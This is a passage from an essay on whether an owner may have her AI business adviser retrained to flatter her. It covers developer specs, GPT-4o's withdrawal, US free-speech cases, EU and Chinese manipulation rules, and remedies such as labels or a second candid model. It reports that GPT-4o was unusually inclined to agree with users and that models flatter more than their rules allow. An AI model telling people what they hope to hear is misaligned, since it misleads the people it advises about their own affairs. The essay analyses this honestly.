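| Approval because she seems to want it | No | No |
| A sincere-sounding assurance that the model thinks is false | Apparently, if she asks explicitly | No |

Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model that valued helpfulness for its own sake could become obsequious. They also think that training even a narrow behaviour can broadly affect a model's understanding of itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If they are right, a model trained to tell one pleasant lie about a loan might learn that pleasing people comes first. That would fit the evidence that trained personas spread to other subjects.

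Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. The joiner may ask why she can't determine that flattery is good for her. An Anthropic supporter could answer that Claude leaves the decision about the loan to her and refuses only to misdescribe the evidence. A frank friend does much the same when he helps someone move into a flat he told her not to rent. This approach is respectful, but it denies her something she asked for, and Anthropic has decided in advance that no explanation from her will change that.

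OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe what the companies are aiming for. In OpenAI's own tests of the whole Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures don't measure flattery separately, but a user may well get more of it than the rules allow. Askell and Carlsmith say that Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. Both documents mainly concern what a user can achieve by asking, and neither gives her the weights.

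### What customers have asked for

OpenAI's style and warmth settings for ChatGPT rest on the assumptions that customers want a different manner and that the company can supply it without changing the advice. The experiments on warmth training give some reason to doubt the second.

The protests over GPT-4o are the best-known evidence about the first. OpenAI restored the model for paying users in August 2025, then removed it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Users organised petitions and an online campaign to save it, and many described the loss as a bereavement. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its users still chose the model on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

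The protesters mostly wanted back a model they knew, and they could miss its warmth without wanting to be misled. But GPT-4o was also unusually inclined to agree with people, even after OpenAI had undone the April 2025 update, and users who loved its manner may not have been able to distinguish its warmth from its agreeableness. The protests show that some people want an agreeable adviser strongly enough to campaign for one. They also show that one company can remove an adviser from all of them on the same day, which could not happen to the joiner while she kept her file.

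### Who decides what is true?

An owner who dislikes her developer's rules can object that somebody has to apply them. Her argument runs:

1. An adviser is candid if it says what the evidence supports.
2. People disagree about what the evidence supports, often in good faith.
3. A rule that imposes candour therefore needs someone to settle those disagreements.
4. If the owner could settle them, the rule would not restrain her.
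5. So somebody else must decide what is true about her own affairs.

The conclusion is uncomfortable even if that person is well informed, and a developer's staff know little about joinery in her town. If a government enforced the rule, it would decide which economic forecasts and readings of the medical evidence an adviser could endorse, and it would often have an interest in the answer.

One reply is that much of what the adviser told the joiner was not open to reasonable dispute. If her repayments are £3,000 a month and a slow winter brings in £2,000 a month after other costs, she is £1,000 short each month, and no government ruling is needed to establish that. But the forecast of £2,000 is a judgment, and most disagreements between owners and advisers are about judgments.

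Another reply is that the developer already decides what the adviser treats as true. Somebody chose the training data and rated the answers, so the candid adviser had already been trained to assess risky loans in a certain way before the joiner bought it. This is correct and weakens the owner's complaint against defaults. But it doesn't justify forbidding her to change them, because a default she can change leaves the final decision to her.

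The most promising reply is that a rule against flattery need not mention truth. An inspector could give an adviser the same accounts twice, once from an owner who hopes to expand and once from one who hopes to be talked out of it. If the adviser's verdict on the forecast changes, it is responding to the owner's hopes, and the inspector can say so without judging the forecast. OpenAI's rule against guessing what people want to hear is close to this test.

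The test catches advisers that flatter the person asking, but not ones that are optimistic about every loan. If the contractor trained the adviser to approve every loan, whoever asked and whatever they hoped, it would pass with a perfect score and still be useless to the joiner. To catch that, the inspector would need a view about which loans are sound. An owner can therefore easily get around a rule that avoids the argument over who decides this, although her adviser would no longer agree with her when she changed her mind.

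### Declining to build a flatterer

A developer can avoid most of this argument by saying that its refusal forces candour on nobody. It only declines to make an agreeable adviser itself, and anyone who wants one can get it elsewhere.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick considered when an owner wrongs people by refusing to sell. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the other holes dried up later. But a medical researcher who invents a cure may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because people are no worse off than if he had never invented it. The developer resembles the researcher because its candid model did not exist until it built one, and the joiner had no more access to flattery before then.

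The comparison with human consultants is weaker in a concentrated market. If the consultants had closed because everyone used three AI companies, and all three refused to flatter, the joiner might be worse off than before those companies existed. She isn't in that position yet, because she can still have an open-weight model retrained or ask her cousin. Flattery also isn't a necessity, since she could still take out the loan if nobody would sell her an agreeable adviser.

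Concentration better supports a different complaint, that the advisers all make the same mistakes. Suppose the three companies' models all underestimated small manufacturers because they had learned from similar data. Millions of owners would get the same candid but mistaken advice. The remedy would be advisers with different assumptions, or a way for the joiner to enter her own, such as her reasons for thinking that her town needs more kitchens than the national figures suggest. She could reasonably demand such a remedy from a dominant company, but the company would not therefore have to tell her what she hoped to hear.

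A developer that refuses to help can reply that the owner is free to go to a rival. That reply defends only the refusal, not a licence that stops her from retraining a model on her own machine. Nor could the leading companies still give that reply if they had agreed never to supply a flatterer, or if they all refused because an official had pressured them.

### American free-speech law

A state that made it an offence to retrain an adviser toward agreement would soon have to defend the law in court. The most relevant recent ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking to them. Some clients, including minors, want to change their sexual attractions or behaviour. A 2019 Colorado law forbade licensed counsellors to attempt this with minors, but allowed counsellors to support clients who were exploring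 their identity or undergoing gender transition.

Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, and that the law restricted speech only incidentally. The Court disagreed, with one justice dissenting. It reasoned that because Chiles only speaks, the law as applied to her regulated speech, and that it let her express one view but not the other. The Court sent the case back for much stricter review. It also held that professionals have much the same free-speech protection as everyone else.

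A candour law would let an adviser tell the joiner that her forecast is too high but forbid it to tell her that the forecast is fine, which looks rather like what Colorado did. It would not be a complete defence for the state to answer that it cared only about accuracy and would equally punish a falsely gloomy adviser. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military honours, under which a California water board member had been charged for saying he had won the Medal of Honor. The four justices in the plurality denied that falsehood alone puts a statement outside the First Amendment. Fraud, which the Amendment does not protect, involves more than saying something untrue. They suggested that the government could expose liars without prosecuting them by publishing a database of genuine medal winners.

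The state could try to regulate the retraining rather than the adviser's words. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a ban on outdoor fires can apply even to someone burning a flag in protest, because the ban does not depend on the message. By that reasoning, a law against all retraining might survive a court challenge more easily than a law against retraining toward agreement. But it would be a much worse law, because it would also stop an owner from making her adviser more candid.

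The ruling also helps the joiner on the question of consent. Colorado's law did not let clients consent to counselling that departed from the usual standard of care, and according to the Court's official summary, this weakened the state's case. The joiner not only consented to flattery but commissioned it.

But Chiles is a person, and no American court has held that an AI system has free-speech rights, so the joiner would probably have to rely on her own rights as a listener. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court reasoned that having to ask would deter people from receiving lawful mail.

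Courts have not settled whether an adviser's answers are speech. In 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. If other courts decide that such output is not speech, *Chiles* will matter much less, and the joiner will have to rely on state protections such as Montana's right-to-compute law.

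### Laws against manipulation

Existing chatbot laws mostly don't restrict flattery. Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. New York requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. An adviser that praised a risky loan would break neither law. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned leading AI companies in a letter that sycophantic and delusional answers might already violate state law, and asked for better testing. Their examples concerned serious harm to vulnerable people, and the letter was addressed to the companies, not to owners who had ordered flattery.

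Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, comes closer. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which can be financial.

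A lender that secretly trained its public adviser to talk customers into ruinous loans would have good reason to fear the ban. If the joiner's workshop were in Munich, her case would be harder to decide. The flattery could lead her to a harmful decision, but she ordered it and knew what it was for, so she could say that nobody had deceived her. A regulator might reply that she had forgotten this by the time she bought the van. It seems unlikely that legislators meant the ban to cover people who manipulate only themselves, but the article doesn't explicitly exempt them.

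In July 2026, China's rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional ties with users took effect. Office software that reads accounts probably falls outside such rules. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft would have forbidden providers to use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. The draft also called for providers to train these services on data that reflected core socialist values. This clearly illustrates what the who-decides argument predicts, because the authority that protects users from manipulation also decides which values they should hear.

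### When the government is the customer

A government can influence advisers without banning any, because it buys so many of them. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully, putting accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledging uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. In December, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

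Truth-seeking is a sensible rule for officials' advisers. Officials decide for other people and have no right to flattery that harms those people, and a public employer is as free as the joiner to specify what it wants. The problem, again, is who applies the rule. The order itself calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideology that distorts AI systems' answers. Whether or not that judgment is right, a company that wants federal contracts now has a reason to train its models with the current administration's idea of truth in mind, and it may sell the same models to everyone else.

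In early 2026 the government, as a customer, opposed a developer's restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would also restrict its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

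The dispute tests the claim that a developer may decline, although it was not about candour. Like the joiner, the Pentagon thought that a tool it had paid for should do what it wanted. It was entitled to take its money to a rival, as she would be, but punishing the developer through its other customers goes further than that. If a buyer that large can make refusal ruinous, a developer's published promise to keep its adviser honest depends on its willingness to lose the contract.

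### A label, a delay or a second opinion

Between forbidding an agreeable adviser and simply handing it over, a developer or a legislature could attach conditions to it.

The mildest condition is a visible label, such as the reminder at the start of each conversation suggested earlier. In the United States this would be the easiest to defend, because the Supreme Court repeated in *Chiles* that courts are more lenient toward laws requiring businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. The wording "Retrained on 3 March to favour the owner's plans" is factual, whereas "Do not rely on this adviser" is more open to dispute. This leniency might cover a label on a contractor's product or invoice, but it fits less well with an adviser running privately in the joiner's office. The joiner could also delete the label, or stop noticing it within a week.

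A cooling-off period would make the owner confirm her order after, say, two weeks. It would catch orders given in a moment of anger at the adviser. The new Model Spec includes a smaller check of this kind. Clubic describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he then orders a chocolate pudding, the model asks him one question and places the order if he confirms. It doesn't question an order of cupcakes for his child's class. The joiner could hardly call such a light check coercion.

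It would not have changed much for her, though. She argued with her adviser for weeks before she called the contractor, and would have confirmed without hesitating. A longer delay would burden her more, and *Lamont* suggests that American courts may be suspicious of making people ask twice for something they may lawfully hear. A delay also would not affect her purchase of the van a year later, unless the retraining expired and she had to order it again.

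The third condition is to keep a candid second opinion available. The developer or contractor would leave the original model in place beside the retrained one, with access to the same accounts, and the adviser would mention when the two disagreed. Like the medal database that the plurality suggested in *Alvarez*, this answers a doubtful statement with more speech and silences nobody. No one needs to be appointed to decide what is true, because the joiner hears both models and chooses.

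We can use the earlier figures for the candid and retrained advisers to estimate the value of consulting both. Suppose that 70% of an owner's plans are good and that, for plans of the same quality, the two advisers' errors are independent. Out of 1,000 plans, the retrained adviser would approve 686 good ones and 285 bad ones. The candid adviser would object to about 69 of those good plans and 228 of the bad ones, so about 77% of the 297 plans it objected to would be bad. If the owner dropped all 297, she would gain about 5.03 per plan, compared with 1.16 if she followed the retrained adviser alone and 5.1 if she had never retrained it.

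Running two models costs more than running one, although for a small firm's questions the difference may be only a few pounds a month. The second model also needs updating whenever the accounts change, or its objections will rest on old figures. The larger drawback is that the owner would hear an objection to nearly three plans in ten, after paying a contractor to be rid of objections. The second model could instead stay silent until she pressed a button, but then it would help only if she remembered the button and wanted to press it.
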